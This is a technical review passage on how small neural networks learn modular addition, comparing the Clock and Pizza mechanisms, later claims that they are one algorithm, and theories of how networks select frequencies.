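Many networks may fall between the two procedures. Since the scores change continuously between the two regions, Zhong and colleagues suggest that some networks are hybrids, with some circles implementing Clock and others Pizza. The procedure can also change during training. In a network with an attention rate of 1, they saw a Pizza-like pattern early on that gradually disappeared, so the label for such a network depends partly on when in training it is examined.

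### Networks without clear circles

The map of Clock and Pizza covers a minority of the networks. Circular embeddings appeared in 34.31% of the one-layer transformers, 9.95% of those with two layers, 11.55% with three and 6.08% with four. In the others, Zhong and colleagues found embeddings that form a line, or a looping curve in three dimensions. They left analyzing these networks to future work, so it is unclear what procedures most of their networks use.

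They sorted the networks by circularity. This score measures how much of each of the four largest principal components of the embeddings a single wave can account for, averaged over the four. The maximum is 100%, and a network counts as circular at 99.5% or more. Models A and B both score about 99.8%.

This test can miss circles. If two circles in an embedding are about equally large, the principal components may mix them. Each component is then a sum of waves at two frequencies, which lowers the score even though the embedding consists entirely of circles. Some of the networks that failed the test may therefore be ordinary Clocks or Pizzas whose circles were mixed, while others may work quite differently. The score alone can't distinguish the two groups.

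Small changes in design also had large effects in networks without attention. Zhong and colleagues trained several types, with all other settings fixed. One type adds the two embeddings and passes the sum through a single layer of neurons. Adding a second layer made the networks more Pizza-like, with lower distance irrelevance and higher circularity. Another type places the embeddings side by side, so its neurons can weight the two inputs differently. These networks were more likely to be non-circular and generally had very high distance irrelevance. When Zhong and colleagues isolated the circles in one of these networks, the pattern was similar to Clock's but not the same.

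### Does the architecture decide, or the seed?

Zhong and colleagues claim that changing the initial weights can change the procedure a network learns. The sweeps are weak evidence for this, because any two runs that ended with different procedures also had different attention rates, and sometimes different widths.

If nearly all networks with low attention rates are Pizzas, whatever their initial weights, then the seed hardly matters far from the boundary, because the attention rate decides the outcome there. Close to the boundary, the seed could have more influence. If a run at α = 0.50 ended as Pizza, one at 0.51 as Clock and one at 0.52 as Pizza again, the cause would probably be the initial weights, since such small changes in α are unlikely to explain the switches. How often this happens depends on how wide the mixed zone is. Zhong and colleagues call the transition sharp in their introduction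 and continuous where they discuss hybrids, and they don't report how many runs fell on the wrong side of the boundary.

Zhong and colleagues don't present a group of runs with identical settings in which some seeds clearly gave Clock and others Pizza. The test at width 1,024 comes closest. It took several tries, which suggests that other seeds gave something else, but the paper doesn't describe the other attempts, which may have been Clocks, non-circular networks or failures to generalize. The paper also says that one type of network without attention is "more likely" to be non-circular. Settings were fixed within each type, so this implies that the outcome varied from run to run. That is evidence that the seed can affect whether the embeddings look circular, but it doesn't show that the seed can determine whether a network learns Clock or Pizza.

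*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to such an experiment. The researchers also used p = 59 and trained hundreds of networks (703 of each type, according to their appendix) with constant attention, learned attention and two designs that have no attention. They recalculated both scores, computing gradient symmetricity over every combination of a, b and c instead of a sample of 100. The scores of the learned-attention networks varied widely and overlapped considerably with those of the constant-attention networks, and neither score always distinguished the two types.

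The two types of transformer had different learning rates and weight decay, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of attention. But within each type the listed settings were the same for all runs, so the wide range among networks with learned attention must come from chance. This is the best evidence that the seed alone can make a network look more like Clock or more like Pizza. These networks had 1,024 neurons and much weaker weight decay than Zhong and colleagues used, so the range in the original setup may be narrower.

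However, networks with different scores may still use the same procedure. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues attribute the range of scores partly to the combination of frequencies that each network learned. If they are right, changing the seed can change a network's score just by changing which frequencies it learns. To measure how the seed affects which procedure a network learns, one would have to fix the attention rate and width near the boundary, train perhaps a hundred networks with different seeds, and classify each by a test that doesn't depend on its frequencies.

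Such a count would also require Clock and Pizza to be separate procedures, which is disputed. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) re-examined the published weights of Model A in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They argue that the model carries out the same algorithm as a Clock network, despite lower-level differences.

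## Re-examining many networks: are Clock and Pizza one algorithm?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* claimed in May 2025 that Model A runs the same algorithm as a Clock network. In December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, largely the same group of researchers, added that the two kinds of transformer also represent their inputs in the same geometric shape. The researchers present both results as support for the universality hypothesis, the idea that networks trained on similar tasks arrive at similar internal solutions. If the hypothesis holds, researchers can learn about many networks by taking one apart. Clock and Pizza had looked like a counterexample on a very simple task.

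The two kinds of transformer have more in common than the names "Clock" and "Pizza" suggest. But most of the new evidence concerns the neurons' inputs. Zhong and colleagues measured the logits, and the difference they found there remains.

### Neurons that add two waves

Nanda and colleagues described each neuron with waves in a and b and products of these waves. McCracken and colleagues looked instead at the preactivation, the number a neuron receives before it replaces negative values with zero. In the first layer, they propose, this number is simply a wave in a plus a wave in b, both with the same frequency k:

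cos(wa − s) + cos(wb − t), where w = 2πk/n.

Here n is the modulus, which does not have to be prime. The angles s and t are the neuron's phases, which set where each wave peaks. The neuron's output weight for a candidate answer c is proportional to cos(wc − s − t). For example, if its waves peak at a = 10 and b = 20, the neuron is most active on that pair and adds most to the logit for 30. McCracken and colleagues call this a simple neuron.

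They contrast this with the earlier description, but both can be right. When a neuron cuts off the negative part of a sum of two waves, its output contains products of those waves, including a wave in a + b. So the neurons can do the multiplication Clock requires even if attention has only added the embeddings.

### Relabelling and approximate cosets

Neurons with different frequencies look unrelated when plotted against a in the usual order. McCracken and colleagues reorder the numbers to make them comparable. For a frequency k that shares no factor with n, they find the step d for which kd leaves remainder 1 when divided by n. At n = 59 and k = 15, the step is 4, because 15 × 4 = 60. When the numbers are listed as 0, 4, 8, …, 56, 1, 5 and so on, the wave of frequency 15 completes one cycle over the whole list. Reordering with the step for its own frequency gives every such neuron a frequency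 of 1. After this reordering, a neuron from Model A, one from Model B and one from a network without attention showed the same curve.

A single circle at frequency 15 therefore differs from one at frequency 17 only in how it orders the numbers. Sets of frequencies are not all equivalent, though, because no single reordering can change several different frequencies to 1 at once.

Numbers that are close together in the new list form what McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. At frequency 15, for example, 22, 26, 30, 34 and 38 form an approximate coset around 30. Neighbors in this set are 1/59 of a turn apart on the circle, so the wave has almost the same value at each.

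An ordinary coset is the exact version, which exists when the frequency and the modulus share a factor. At n = 66 and k = 11, the wave repeats every six numbers, so it has the same value at 0, 6, 12, …, 60. At n = 67, a wave of the same frequency never repeats exactly, and the neuron's activity falls off gradually from one number to the next.

McCracken and colleagues prove that simple neurons in the first layer are active only on approximate cosets, and that later neurons combine these sets. The proof is short because the positive half of any wave is a run of neighbors in the relabelled list, so the property holds for all waves. The theorem usefully describes such neurons, but Clock and Pizza both work with waves, so it could hardly have held for one and not the other.

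### From the Chinese remainder theorem to an approximate version

The Chinese remainder theorem states that if a modulus is a product of factors with no common divisor, a number's remainders modulo those factors determine the number. To compute 8 + 11 modulo 15, one can work modulo 3 and modulo 5 instead. Modulo 3, the sum is 2 + 2, which leaves 1. Modulo 5, it is 3 + 1 = 4. The numbers below 15 that leave 1 modulo 3 are 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13, and those that leave 4 modulo 5 are 4, 9 and 14. Each list is a coset, and the answer is the only number in both, 4, which matches 8 + 11 = 19 modulo 15.

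A prime such as 59 has no factors to split it into. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks follow an approximate version, in which each frequency selects an approximate coset around the right answer and the logits combine these selections. Model A's main frequencies are 3, 15 and 17. If the right answer is 30, the closest numbers on each circle are:

| Frequency | Step | Numbers within two steps of 30 |
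|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 49, 10, **30**, 50, 11 |
| 15 | 4 | 22, 26, **30**, 34, 38 |
| 17 | 7 | 16, 23, **30**, 37, 44 |

Only 30 is in all three rows. The cutoff at two steps is artificial, though, because a wave has no sharp edge. Each of these waves is positive at 29 of the 59 numbers, and nine numbers get a positive value from all three. The number 30 stands out because its total is highest. If each frequency contributes a plain cosine, 30 scores 3, and the next highest, 10 and 50, score 1.94. So the network adds graded values, whereas the exact theorem intersects sets. The rotation procedure of Nanda and colleagues also ends by adding cosines over frequencies, so the new account describes the same step as the old one here.

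### How many frequencies are enough

McCracken and colleagues estimate how many frequencies such a vote needs. They suppose that a network draws m frequencies at random and weights them equally, so the right answer scores m. With probability at least ρ, its lead over every other candidate is more than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For n = 59, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the numerator is 8.16 and the denominator is 2.45. The bound is 3.33, so four random frequencies are enough for at least an even chance of a lead above 0.4. For n = 4,013, a modulus 68 times larger, the bound is 6.78, so seven are enough. The bound grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of n.

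The proof is heuristic, as its appendix states, because it replaces cosines with parabolas and counts with volumes. Its estimate is probably too conservative in this example, since the same calculation gives about a 94% chance of success with four frequencies before the final approximation.

The estimate implies that a handful of frequencies would be enough, but it doesn't explain why training settles on so few. It also assumes Clock's plain cosines, which lack the extra factor that shrinks Pizza's margins for some pairs, so the guarantee doesn't apply unchanged to a Pizza network.

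### Sweeps over depth, architecture and modulus

The main strength of this work is the number of networks it tested. McCracken and colleagues trained transformers and networks without attention, with one to four layers, over a large grid of learning rates and weight decays, using ten seeds at every combination. They then replaced the neurons with fitted waves. A combination passed only if all ten networks still got every answer right, and a large share of the grid passed.

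In networks without attention, the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b was enough to describe the neurons in every layer. In transformers, it was not enough after the first layer, because many neurons in later layers also contained a wave in a + b. Clock predicts this wave, but it appeared later in the network than it would have if attention had finished the multiplication.

Width also affected how clean the waves were. In groups of 500 networks at n = 59, small secondary frequencies distorted the waves at a width of 512 neurons and weakened as the width grew towards 16,384.

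The number of frequencies grew roughly as the logarithm of the modulus n, in transformers up to n = 4,013 and in networks without attention up to n = 4,999. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, a related workshop paper by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, reports that the growth was nearly identical for constant and learned attention. A network with a single hidden layer and no learned embedding instead used every available frequency. Adding either an embedding or a second layer reduced these to a handful, for reasons McCracken and colleagues don't know.

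The results for composite moduli are harder to interpret because McCracken and colleagues count both a preference for exact cosets and the lack of one as evidence for their theory, so the theory doesn't predict either outcome. In 5,000 networks trained at n = 66, every architecture favored frequencies that give exact cosets. They call this strong evidence that training pushes networks toward something like the exact theorem. At n = 91, which is 7 × 13, they trained networks without attention from 100,000 seeds and found every frequency about equally often, with no preference for exact cosets. They count this as evidence too, since networks apparently learn the same thing whether or not exact cosets are available.

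The number of classes may explain the difference. At n = 66, networks needed noticeably fewer neurons for frequency 33, which separates only odd from even numbers, and frequency 22, which sorts numbers into three classes. At n = 91, exact cosets sort numbers into at least seven classes, so they may reduce the number of neurons less. McCracken and colleagues leave open why some exact cosets are more common than others.

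With so many seeds, McCracken and colleagues could also see that the frequencies within one network are not independent. A network that had learned frequency 2, for example, was less likely to have learned 1 or 4.

McCracken and colleagues also say they have solved the puzzle of the non-circular embeddings, which Zhong and colleagues left for future work in 2023. In a network trained at n = 91, the principal components of the embeddings came in pairs, with one frequency per pair. Plotting the two components of a pair gave a circle, while plotting components from different pairs gave looping curves like those in the 2023 paper. Mismatched components probably explain many of the odd-looking plots, but they can't explain low circularity scores, because the score tests each component separately, regardless of which two are plotted together.

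### Discs and tori

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues started from the same simple neurons, but grouped the first-layer neurons by frequency and studied each group as a whole. In a group of 100 neurons, each input pair (a, b) gives 100 preactivations, which are the coordinates of a point. The points for all the pairs form a shape. For simple neurons, this shape depends on how the two phases s and t are related.

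If s = t in every neuron, the preactivation equals

(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) × cos(s) + (sin(wa) + sin(wb)) × sin(s).

The whole group then responds to only two quantities, cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb). These are twice the coordinates of Pizza's averaged point, and across all input pairs they fill a disc. If s and t vary separately, the group responds to four quantities, the cosine and sine of each input's angle, which preserve both angles. The input pairs then form a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

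This is their Theorem 4.1. It assumes that the neurons are simple and that the phases for a and for b have the same distribution. The second assumption is reasonable because a + b = b + a. Under these assumptions, the result is the disc if the phases match perfectly and a four-dimensional shape otherwise.

In an exact Clock, attention would already have added the angles, so the points passed to the neurons would form a ring, with one position for each value of a + b, instead of either shape. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues point out that this ring can't occur under the theorem's assumptions. But the assumption of simple neurons already excludes it, since a wave in a plus a wave in b never equals a wave in a + b. Whether trained networks contain the ring therefore has to be measured.

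Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded Models A and B, the original networks of Zhong and colleagues, and examined one group of neurons in each, at frequency 17 in Model A and 21 in Model B. In both, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variation, as they would for a ring, but the points filled a disc. The neurons in both groups were most active when a and b were equal and became less active as a and b moved apart, which had been considered the mark of Pizza.

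At frequency 21, then, Model B's attention mostly adds the embeddings. It multiplies a little, but the neurons do most of the multiplication. In networks with learned attention, a few first-layer neurons also received a wave in a + b, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe attention here as a weak nonlinearity. The neurons' large share of the multiplication is a bigger problem for the idealized Clock, in which attention does all of it, than for Nanda and colleagues, who had already assigned part of it to the neurons.

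### Comparing hundreds of networks

To find out whether these two models are typical, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues turned to the networks for which they had recomputed the 2023 scores. For each neuron, they recorded the input pair that activates it most. If its phases match, this pair lies on the diagonal of the table, where a = b. They then compared the architectures with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. Values are comparable only within a column:

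| Architectures compared | Most active pair | Distance of that pair from the diagonal | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and learned attention | 0.034 | 0.071 | 0.775 | 0.208 |
| Added embeddings and constant attention | 0.097 | 0.303 | 1.273 | 0.753 |
| Added embeddings and learned attention | 0.124 | 0.389 | 0.969 | 0.708 |
| Constant attention and side-by-side embeddings | 0.199 | 0.632 | 1.350 | 1.226 |
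| Learned attention and side-by-side embeddings | 0.172 | 0.570 | 1.236 | 1.099 |

The two kinds of transformer are the closest pair in every column. All the differences are statistically significant, but with thousands of neurons in each sample even a trivial difference would be, so the sizes are more informative. The transformers are nearly alike in where their neurons are most active, but they differ in gradient symmetricity. The appendix labels the value of 0.775 a very strong difference, yet it concludes that they are very close under all metrics. Part of the gap in gradient symmetricity comes from the design of constant attention.

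Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also counted the holes in the shapes, using 100 seeds for each architecture at depths of one, two and three layers. A disc has no holes, a ring has one loop, and a torus has two independent loops and an enclosed space. In the first layer, both kinds of transformer and the networks that add the embeddings mostly had discs, while the networks that place them side by side had tori. Later layers and the logits had discs or rings. The discs in the logits that the team checked by hand were actually rings with holes too small for the method to detect.

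In *The Geometry and Topology of Modular Addition Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues conclude from such results that Clock and Pizza are topologically and geometrically equivalent. The topological part of this claim is weaker than it sounds, because counting holes can't detect the difference that Zhong and colleagues measured. Pizza's extra factor pulls some points towards the center, which turns a thin ring into a wide one, but a wide ring still has exactly one loop.

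The torus in networks with side-by-side embeddings follows from their architecture. When a network adds the embeddings first, each neuron applies the same weights to both inputs, so its two phases must be equal. When the embeddings stay separate, each neuron has its own weights for each input, and training can set the phases separately. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count this as the same computation, because adding coordinates turns the torus into the disc. But that addition discards information about the individual inputs, since the disc keeps only their sum and squeezes pairs of nearly opposite inputs together at its center.

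### What the phases do to the logits

The phases also connect the new measurements to the old ones. Suppose that a group contains many simple neurons and that their peaks are spread evenly around the circle. Adding up their outputs gives a contribution to the logit of c that is proportional to

cos(w(a + b − c)) × the average over neurons of |cos((w(a − b) − (s − t))/2)|.

If the phases match, s − t is zero and the second part is Pizza's extra factor. If the phases are unrelated, s − t takes every value equally often, and the second part averages about 0.64 whatever the inputs are. This leaves the Clock formula, even though attention has not multiplied anything. Between these extremes, the factor gradually depends less on the inputs as the phases become less closely matched. If s − t is spread evenly between −90 and 90 degrees, the factor averages 0.90 for equal inputs and 0.37 for opposite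 ones, compared with 1 and 0 in a pure Pizza.

On this account, Clock and Pizza logits are the two ends of a scale, and a network's position depends on how closely its phases match. This explains why networks with side-by-side embeddings had very high distance irrelevance in 2023. It also fits the results of Sager and colleagues, whose networks received their inputs side by side and had distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990 in every run. Adding the Pizza formula to a fit of the logits explained at most another 0.12% of the variation, compared with 19% for artificial Pizza logits. They were right to reject Pizza as a description of the logits, but this doesn't show whether Clock requires attention.

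Model B is still puzzling because its phases at frequency 21 must nearly match, so its logits should depend on the difference between a and b, yet when Zhong and colleagues reduced it to a single circle, its accuracy did not depend on that difference. The few neurons that receive a wave in a + b may be the reason. The other neurons are almost inactive for nearly opposite inputs, so these few could determine the answer there while contributing less than 1% of the variation in the preactivations. Nobody seems to have tested this by deleting them.

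### Same algorithm at which level?

Whether Clock and Pizza are one algorithm depends on which features of a network one compares:

| What one compares | Constant and learned attention | Side-by-side embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the whole table | Same | Same |
| Template: a few frequencies vote for the answer | Same | Same |
| Shape of the first-layer preactivations | Nearly the same, a disc | Different, a torus |
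| Effect of a − b on the logits | Strong in Model A, weak in Model B; overlapping ranges over many seeds | Weak |
| Which frequencies, and which neurons carry them | Varies with the seed | Varies with the seed |

McCracken and colleagues define a network's algorithm as its overall strategy and compare it to breadth-first search, a way of exploring a graph that programmers can implement with different data structures. By this definition, all these networks share an algorithm. Zhong and colleagues used the term more narrowly, to mean how the network combines the two inputs at a given frequency.

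McCracken and colleagues also refer to the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what problem a system solves, how it solves it and how the hardware carries this out. They place their shared template at the first level, so networks could still differ at the second, where most people would look for an algorithm. The related workshop paper by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues is more specific about what is shared. According to its abstract, both kinds of transformer contain Pizza-like neurons in the first layer and Clock-like waves in later layers and the logits.

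Most of the 2023 measurements still hold. Neither study contradicts the finding that the Pizza formula fits Model A's logits much better than the Clock formula does. Models A and B also still respond differently when all but one circle is removed. Predicting how a damaged network will fail requires knowing this difference, which the shared template doesn't capture.

The sharp division into two kinds of network has not held up. Learned attention doesn't reliably produce a distinct Clock, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that the 2023 scores mainly reflect whether the phases match. If so, changing the seed of a network with learned attention moves it along a scale, and the number of "Clock seeds" and "Pizza seeds" would depend on the chosen cutoff.

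Both studies passed peer review, the first for the NeurIPS 2025 main track and the second as an ICLR 2026 poster. As of late 2026, Zhong and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, and no independent group appears to have repeated the phase measurements on the original transformers. The extensions so far share authors with these studies. For example, *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure* (McCracken, Ayestas Hilgert and colleagues, 2026) reports a multidimensional version of the remainder theorem in networks that add lists of numbers modulo a prime. Sager and colleagues, who are independent, still treat Pizza as a separate algorithm, but they tested for it in fully connected networks, while the dispute is about transformers with constant or learned attention.

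## Theory: what decides which frequencies a network learns

The learned frequencies change from seed to seed, whether or not Clock and Pizza count as one algorithm. Addition modulo a prime gives no frequency an advantage, so the random choices in each run must determine which ones the network learns. He et al. worked out how small differences in a simple network's initial weights determine which frequency each neuron learns. How much this affects the set of frequencies learned by the whole network depends on the network's design, because some networks learn every frequency whatever the seed.

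### What symmetry settles and what it leaves open

Multiplying every number by the same nonzero u keeps the table correct and turns frequency k into ku. For any training run, we can therefore construct a second one in which each number a starts with the weights that ua had in the first, both as an input and as a candidate answer. The second run trains on the pair (a, b) whenever the first trained on (ua, ub). The two runs then go through exactly the same steps under different labels, so wherever the first learns frequency k, the second learns ku. Ordinary random initialization treats all numbers alike, so the two starting points are equally likely, and so are the two outcomes.

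When p is prime, any given frequency can be turned into any other by multiplying it by some u modulo p. At p = 113, for example, multiplying by 90 turns 14 into 17. Before the random draw, every frequency is therefore equally likely to be learned. If networks keep four of the 56 frequencies on average, each frequency will turn up in about one network in 14. This argument holds only if each run trains on the complete table or on a fresh random selection of pairs. If all runs share one selection, as in some experiments by Sager and colleagues, that selection could make some frequencies more likely than others.

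A composite modulus n breaks the symmetry between frequencies, because multiplying by u is reversible only if u shares no factor with n, and such a u can't change which factors a frequency k shares with n. At n = 66, the 33 frequencies therefore fall into seven groups, and 11, 22 and 33 are each alone in a group. Frequencies in different groups may have different chances of being learned, which is consistent with the preference for exact cosets that McCracken and colleagues found at this modulus.

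Even when p is prime, the relabelling symmetry doesn't imply that all sets of frequencies are equally likely. There are 3,819,816 ways to choose five frequencies out of 56. Relabelling connects each set with 55 others, so the sets form 68,211 classes of 56. For example, multiplying by 8 turns the frequencies of the main network in the study by Nanda and colleagues (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) into 1, 54, 11, 3 and 36. These two sets are equally likely and work equally well, but the symmetry doesn't relate either of them to a set in another class.

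The classes can differ greatly in quality. With plain cosines of equal weight, the main network's five frequencies put the right answer 2.41 ahead of the best wrong one. Frequencies 1 to 5 would put it only 0.085 ahead, because neighboring numbers are close together on all five circles. Training may therefore favor some classes over others. McCracken and colleagues saw something like this at n = 91, where networks with frequency 2 were less likely to also have 1 or 4. By symmetry, networks with any frequency that shares no factor with 91 are less likely to also have its half or its double.

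So for prime p, chance alone determines which of the 56 sets in a class a network learns, though the class itself may be partly predictable. To find out how a particular run ends up with its set, one has to track the weights during training.

### Frequencies growing inside one neuron

He et al. analyze a network with no embedding. It receives each number as a one-hot input, a list of p entries that are all zero except for a one at that number's position. Each neuron has one input weight for every number. The neuron adds its weights for a and b, squares the sum, and passes the result to the p logits through p output weights.

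Any list of p numbers can be written as a sum of waves, so every neuron initially contains all (p − 1)/2 frequencies. Each frequency has a magnitude α and a phase φ in the neuron's input weights, and a magnitude β and a phase ψ in its output weights.

Squaring the sum of the two input waves produces, among other terms, a wave in a + b with phase 2φ. The output weights turn this into a contribution to the logit of candidate c that is proportional to

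cos(w(a + b − c) + D), where D = 2φ − ψ.

The contribution is largest for the right answer when D is zero, and the right answer gets the lowest score when D is 180 degrees. He et al. call D the phase difference and call its distance from zero around the circle the misalignment.

When all weights are very small, the logits are close to zero and the network gives every candidate a probability of about 1/p. The error that training corrects is then almost the same whatever the other neurons and frequencies are doing, so each frequency in each neuron changes independently of the rest. Its magnitudes and phase difference follow three equations:

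- dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D
- dβ/dt = pα² cos D
- dD/dt = −p(4β + α²/β) sin D

The first two equations describe how the magnitude of a frequency changes. When the frequency is well aligned, its magnitude grows quickly because increasing it raises the logit of the right answer. If the misalignment is more than 90 degrees, cos D is negative and the magnitude shrinks. The third equation describes how the phases rotate, which always moves D towards zero. Larger magnitudes speed up both processes, so a frequency with a small early lead extends it.

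Alignment happens early. If α and β start equal and β has grown by a factor of R, sin D equals its starting value divided by R(2R² − 1). By the time β has doubled, sin D is therefore 14 times smaller, and an initial misalignment of 60 degrees has fallen below 4 degrees.

The table follows three frequencies in one neuron with the same starting magnitudes. The values come from solving the equations numerically, and each is the factor by which β has grown:

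| Starting misalignment | When the first has grown tenfold | When the first has grown a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees | 10 | 100 |
| 60 degrees | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| 120 degrees | 1.6 | 1.9 |

The neuron's second frequency is half as large as the first at one point and one eleventh as large soon afterwards. Both are still growing, but the first grows so much faster that it comes to account for nearly all of the neuron's weights. He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism, where a frequency's ticket is its initial magnitudes and misalignment.

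Their Corollary 6.1 makes this precise for a single neuron in which all frequencies start with the same small magnitude κ and random phases. The frequency with the smallest initial misalignment comes to dominate, and with probability approaching 1 as p grows, it does so within a time of order log p/(pκ).

### How much the proof covers

The corollary assumes that the neurons square their input, that the network trains on the complete table, and that training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The proof also uses the simplified equations, which are accurate only while the weights stay small.

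The assumption of equal magnitudes is probably the most important one for prediction. In a random initialization, the magnitudes of the different frequencies in a neuron typically vary by about half their average. According to the same equations, a frequency with a misalignment of 60 degrees would keep up with one at 10 degrees if both its starting magnitudes were about 8% larger. At 120 degrees, they would need to be about 44% larger. In a real network, the initial magnitudes may therefore often matter more than the phases. He and colleagues say that large magnitudes and small misalignments both help, but the corollary doesn't cover cases in which the two favor different frequencies.

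Their experiments relax these assumptions. The main network, with p = 23 and 512 neurons, started from ordinary random weights. Its neurons replaced negative inputs with zero instead of squaring their inputs, and it trained with AdamW, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight. Each neuron still ended up with a single frequency, and its output phase was twice its input phase, as the equations predict.

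They also swapped the neuron function after training. The network still got every answer right when its neurons squared their inputs or took absolute values. When the neurons cubed their inputs or left them unchanged, accuracy fell to about 4%, which is what guessing among 23 answers would give. The learned weights therefore also work with squaring neurons, which partly justifies studying that simpler case. But the test doesn't cover training, where the two kinds of neuron behave differently. Squaring often made training unstable, because a few well-aligned neurons grew much faster than the others.

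He et al. have a partial result for ordinary neurons. A neuron that starts with a single frequency mostly keeps it, but also develops small components at multiples of that frequency. For example, a neuron that started with frequency 1 later had small components at 3 and 5 in its input weights and at 2 and 3 in its output weights. The size of these components is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the multiple. Because these neurons started with only one frequency, the result doesn't address which of several would come to dominate.

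The evidence for the competition itself is a plot that follows all the frequencies in one neuron and a map of how large a frequency becomes from different starting magnitudes and misalignments. Both fit the theory. A stronger test would be to predict the final frequency of all 512 neurons from their initial weights and count the correct predictions, but He and colleagues don't report such a count.

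They also trained a network on 75% of the table with strong weight decay. At the end of memorization, around step 2,200, each neuron was already dominated by one frequency, with some noise at the others that weight decay later removed. In this run, frequency selection was therefore well under way before the network generalized.

### Networks that learn every frequency

If each neuron independently learns one frequency, with all frequencies equally likely, a wide network is almost certain to learn them all. At p = 23, about 47 of the 512 neurons would learn each of the 11 frequencies, and the chance of missing one is negligible. The trained network did use all 11. At p = 113, 512 independent neurons would miss at least one of the 56 frequencies in fewer than 1% of runs. A network with only 40 neurons would learn about 29 of the 56, and the seed would determine which.

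Gromov wrote down weights for a network that uses every frequency in this way. Its neurons have the same form as the simple neurons of McCracken and colleagues, with two random input phases and an output phase equal to their sum. The waves that peak at the right answer therefore reinforce each other, while the unwanted terms have random phases and largely cancel when there are enough neurons. If there are more neurons than frequencies, the extra neurons repeat frequencies with new phases, which improves the cancellation.

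Gromov trained such networks with plain gradient descent and with AdamW, and both produced approximately these weights, including several copies of each frequency in wide networks. The phases approximately satisfied the condition, and did so more closely with AdamW. Trained networks also needed fewer neurons than the formula with random phases, apparently because training adjusts the phases so that the unwanted terms cancel better.

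The network of He and colleagues adds the two inputs first, so each neuron has the same phase for a and b. Some unwanted terms then can't cancel. With squaring neurons and all frequencies equally represented, the logit of candidate c is proportional to

−1 + p/2 (if c = a + b) + p/4 (if c = 2a) + p/4 (if c = 2b),

with all sums modulo p. For 3 + 5 at p = 23, the right answer, 8, scores 10.5. The doubles of the inputs, 6 and 10, score 4.75 each, and all other candidates score −1. The false peaks come from the same matched phases that produce Pizza's extra factor. They lower the margin but don't change the answer.

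One reason training spreads a network over all frequencies is that this makes the margin larger. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) characterizes the networks with the largest margins on the task, under a nonstandard limit on the size of the weights. A paper by He and colleagues connects this to ordinary training by showing that, while the weights are very small, reducing the usual loss is approximately the same as increasing the average margin, defined as the right answer's logit minus the mean of all the logits.

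They also built networks by hand, with 128 neurons and weights of a fixed size, and varied only the number of frequencies. For each number, they averaged the loss over all possible sets:

| Frequencies used (p = 23) | Average loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| All 11 | 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | – |

With the same number of neurons, using all the frequencies gave by far the lowest loss and the largest lead for the right answer. Sets of the same size can also differ in quality. For sets of four frequencies, the standard deviation of the loss is more than half the average. For single frequencies, symmetry rules out any real difference, so the standard deviation of 0.02 presumably comes from details such as how the phases were chosen.

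So in wide networks of this type, the seed affects only which frequency and phase each neuron learns and, slightly, how many neurons learn each frequency.

### Networks that keep only a few

Networks with trained embeddings usually keep only a few frequencies. If the 512 neurons studied by Nanda and colleagues had each learned a frequency independently, nearly all 56 frequencies would have appeared instead of three to five. A plausible explanation is that all the neurons receive input from the same embeddings. A frequency that is strong in the embeddings gives every neuron a larger input, so the neurons tend to learn the same few frequencies. The equations for separate neurons don't describe this situation.

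In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied experimentally which frequencies a network learns. They trained networks to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 59. Each network concatenates the 128-entry embeddings of a and b and passes them through two layers of 100 neurons. They trained each one on 80% of the addition table with strong weight decay. For each of the 29 frequencies, they measured the signal, the total squared size of that wave across the 128 entries. A random embedding contains all 29 frequencies at similar strength, but after training only three to five have a sizeable signal and the rest are almost zero.

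To test whether the initial embedding determines which frequencies survive, they trained 50 networks from the same initial embedding, each with new random weights in the other layers and a new selection of training pairs. They repeated this for ten embeddings. The correlation between a frequency's initial signal and the share of runs in which it survived was 0.85. Because this uses survival rates over many runs, it overstates how well the initial signal predicts the result of a single run. The same embedding also led to different frequencies in different runs, so the other weights and the training pairs matter too.

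The initial signals differ only slightly. For random embeddings of this size, their standard deviation is about 9% of their mean, so training must amplify small advantages. The simplified equations for single neurons also amplify small advantages, although they describe a different kind of network.

To test whether this correlation was causal, Ding and colleagues enlarged or shrank one frequency in the initial embedding and left the others unchanged. The frequency survived in nearly every run when its signal was much higher than the rest, and rarely survived when it was much lower. This is good evidence that the initial signal affects the outcome. They found no clear effect of how closely a frequency's initial pattern resembled a circle.

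In another test, the embeddings started with two strong frequencies and almost nothing at the others. The stronger one always survived, and the weaker one survived more often the closer the two were in strength. Sometimes, instead of keeping both, the network strengthened a frequency that had started at almost zero.

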